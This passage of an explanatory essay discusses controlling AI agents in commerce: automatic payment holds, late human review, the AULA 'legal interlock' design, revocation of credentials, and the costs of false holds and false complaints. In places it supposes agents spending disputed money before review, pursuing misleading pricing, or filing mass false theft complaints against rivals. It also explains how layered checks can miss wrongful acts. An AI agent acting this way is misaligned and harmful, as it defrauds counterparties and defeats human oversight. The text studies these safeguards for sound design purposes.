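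Software could also decide the dispute, with a human reviewing the result later. Britain already handles disputes over building contracts in a similar way, though with human adjudicators. Either side can get a decision within 28 days, and the loser has to comply at once but can still take the whole dispute to court. With agents, a program might compare B's signed order with A's delivery record and hold the $500 within seconds, and a person would then confirm or reverse the decision within a week. The program should hold the money instead of paying it to B, because B's agent could spend it before the review.

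Late review is a weak safeguard if the people affected don't know how to ask for it. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts automatically, as an example of automated decisions causing large-scale harm. The government wrongly recovered about A$750 million from some 381,000 people before it abandoned the method. Many of them could not find payslips from years earlier to prove the calculation wrong. A marketplace should therefore review every automatic decision above a certain amount, whether or not the losing party complains.

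### Putting the law's decision before the act

Blycha and colleagues go further and try to complete all three steps before an agent acts. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would work roughly like this for a payment from A's agent to B's:

1. **Registration.** An independent register links A's agent to A, so attribution is complete before anything goes wrong.
2. **Mandate.** A signs a legal document that sets out what the agent may do, in ordinary language and, where possible, in code.
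3. **Check.** A component called the legal interlock compares each proposed act with the mandate and with any contract between A and B. It allows the act, denies it, refers it to a named person or forwards it to another system that has the authority to decide.
4. **Counterpart's check.** B's own interlock separately tests the same payment against the contract. For large payments, the contract can require both interlocks to approve.
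5. **Revocation.** If A withdraws the agent's authority, every credential that derives from it becomes invalid, including those of any agents it has created.

Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance". The responsible person makes the decision when signing the mandate, much as an investor sets a share's selling price in advance. Only cases that the mandate doesn't settle go to a human, whose approval covers only that specific act. AULA may also use a machine-learning component that learns from the human's past decisions and can deny or refer an act, but can never allow one that the mandate forbids.

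This would reduce T to zero or less for an act that the mandate clearly forbids, because the money never leaves. But it may miss acts that nobody thought to forbid. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a spending limit and a list of approved customers would both allow a pricing practice that misleads those customers. Similarly, B's interlock would stop a false $500 invoice only if the contract required proof that A had done the work.

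Revocation also takes time to work, because a counterparty that hasn't yet learned of it can keep accepting the credential until it expires. If credentials last an hour, a thief with a copy of the key has at most an hour to use it. Shorter lifetimes reduce that risk but more often leave honest agents without a valid credential when the connection to the issuing system fails. Under common law, a principal can also remain bound to someone who dealt with its agent in good faith without knowing that the agent's authority had ended. Parties can agree by contract that an electronic revocation counts as notice, but binding anyone outside the contract would require legislation.

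AULA also relies on several safeguards to catch what any one of them misses. If three checks each miss 20 per cent of wrongful acts and fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of those acts get past all three. If all three use the same AI model and have the same blind spots, up to 20 per cent could get through. Blycha and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend using different models and organisations for different checks. Adding checks also stops more honest acts by mistake. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 1 per cent of honest acts will together stop almost 3 per cent.

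The design is mostly untested. Simulations on a supercomputer are under way, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet published the results or measured how much time the interlock adds to each act. They also accept that a determined operator can stay outside the system, as one could with any register of agents.

### What mistaken holds cost

Wrongly stopping an act can also do harm. If an interlock blocks a payment that A owes B, A may be in breach of contract, so Blycha and colleagues want both parties to agree on how far the software can restrict an agent.

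Most automatic holds will be mistakes, as will most account suspensions by hosts. Suppose a marketplace handles a million transfers a day, of which 100 are thefts of $5,000 each. Its software catches 90 per cent of the thefts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest transfers. It will hold 90 thefts and about 1,000 honest payments, so 92 per cent of its holds will be wrong.

The holds save up to $450,000 a day, so they are still worthwhile if each mistake costs less than about $450. The cost of a mistake depends mainly on how long the hold lasts, as the assumed costs in this table illustrate.

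| Length of hold | Cost of each mistake | Cost of 1,000 mistakes | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $5 | $5,000 | $445,000 |
| One day | $200 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| One week | $1,500 | $1,500,000 | −$1,050,000 |

But a ten-minute hold is useful only if the marketplace can decide in that time whether to release the payment. If a person needs ten minutes for each of the 1,090 holds, the marketplace needs about 23 full-time reviewers, and more at busy hours. It could instead run a slower, more careful program during the ten minutes. If that program released 90 per cent of the honest payments and kept holding 95 per cent of the thefts, four reviewers could handle the roughly 186 cases left. The marketplace would lose about $22,500 a day to thefts the program released by mistake.

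These totals combine gains to owners who would have lost money to thieves with costs to honest firms. The same firm may be held up repeatedly because its agent trades in an unusual way. A late payment can also make other agents miss their own payments, so a mistake may cost well over $200. The marketplace could use some of its savings to compensate the firms it holds up by mistake, which would also give it a reason to improve its software.

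### False claims and the right to be heard

If a complaint is enough to trigger a hold, a dishonest firm can use false complaints to block competitors. Its agent could accuse a rival's agent of theft just before an auction and win because the rival could not bid. It could also file thousands of such complaints at almost no cost.

A deposit like the one suggested for stablecoin freezes can remove the profit from false claims. Suppose freezing a rival's account for a day is worth $300 to the accuser, and a later review exposes 60 per cent of false claims. The deposit must then be at least $500 to offset the accuser's expected gain. An honest victim would have to put up the same deposit and might lose it if its evidence were poor. With a 10 per cent chance of that, reporting a theft would cost an honest victim $50 on average, which would discourage reports of small losses. The marketplace could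 avoid this by keeping the deposit only when the reviewer finds that the claim was dishonest, not merely unproven.

The US Supreme Court has ruled on when a state may seize property before hearing from its owner. In *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant* (1974), it upheld a Louisiana procedure that let a judge order the seizure of goods without notice. The creditor had to swear to specific facts and provide a bond, and the debtor could get a hearing immediately afterwards. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), it rejected a procedure that let a claimant put a legal hold on a man's home without notice, a bond or any special urgency. A fast hold on an agent's assets could meet *Mitchell*'s requirements for a sworn statement and a bond fairly easily, since software can check a signed statement and a deposit in seconds. A prompt hearing is harder to provide if it requires a human and a marketplace issues a thousand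 holds a day.

These constitutional limits apply to the state and generally not to a private marketplace that acts under its own terms. European data protection law gives individuals some protection against important decisions made entirely by software, but it does not protect companies. A firm whose agent's account is frozen by mistake will therefore depend mostly on the contract it accepted when it joined. If the contract doesn't promise a human review within a fixed time, the firm may have to go to court to get its money released, through the same slow process that the automatic hold was meant to avoid.
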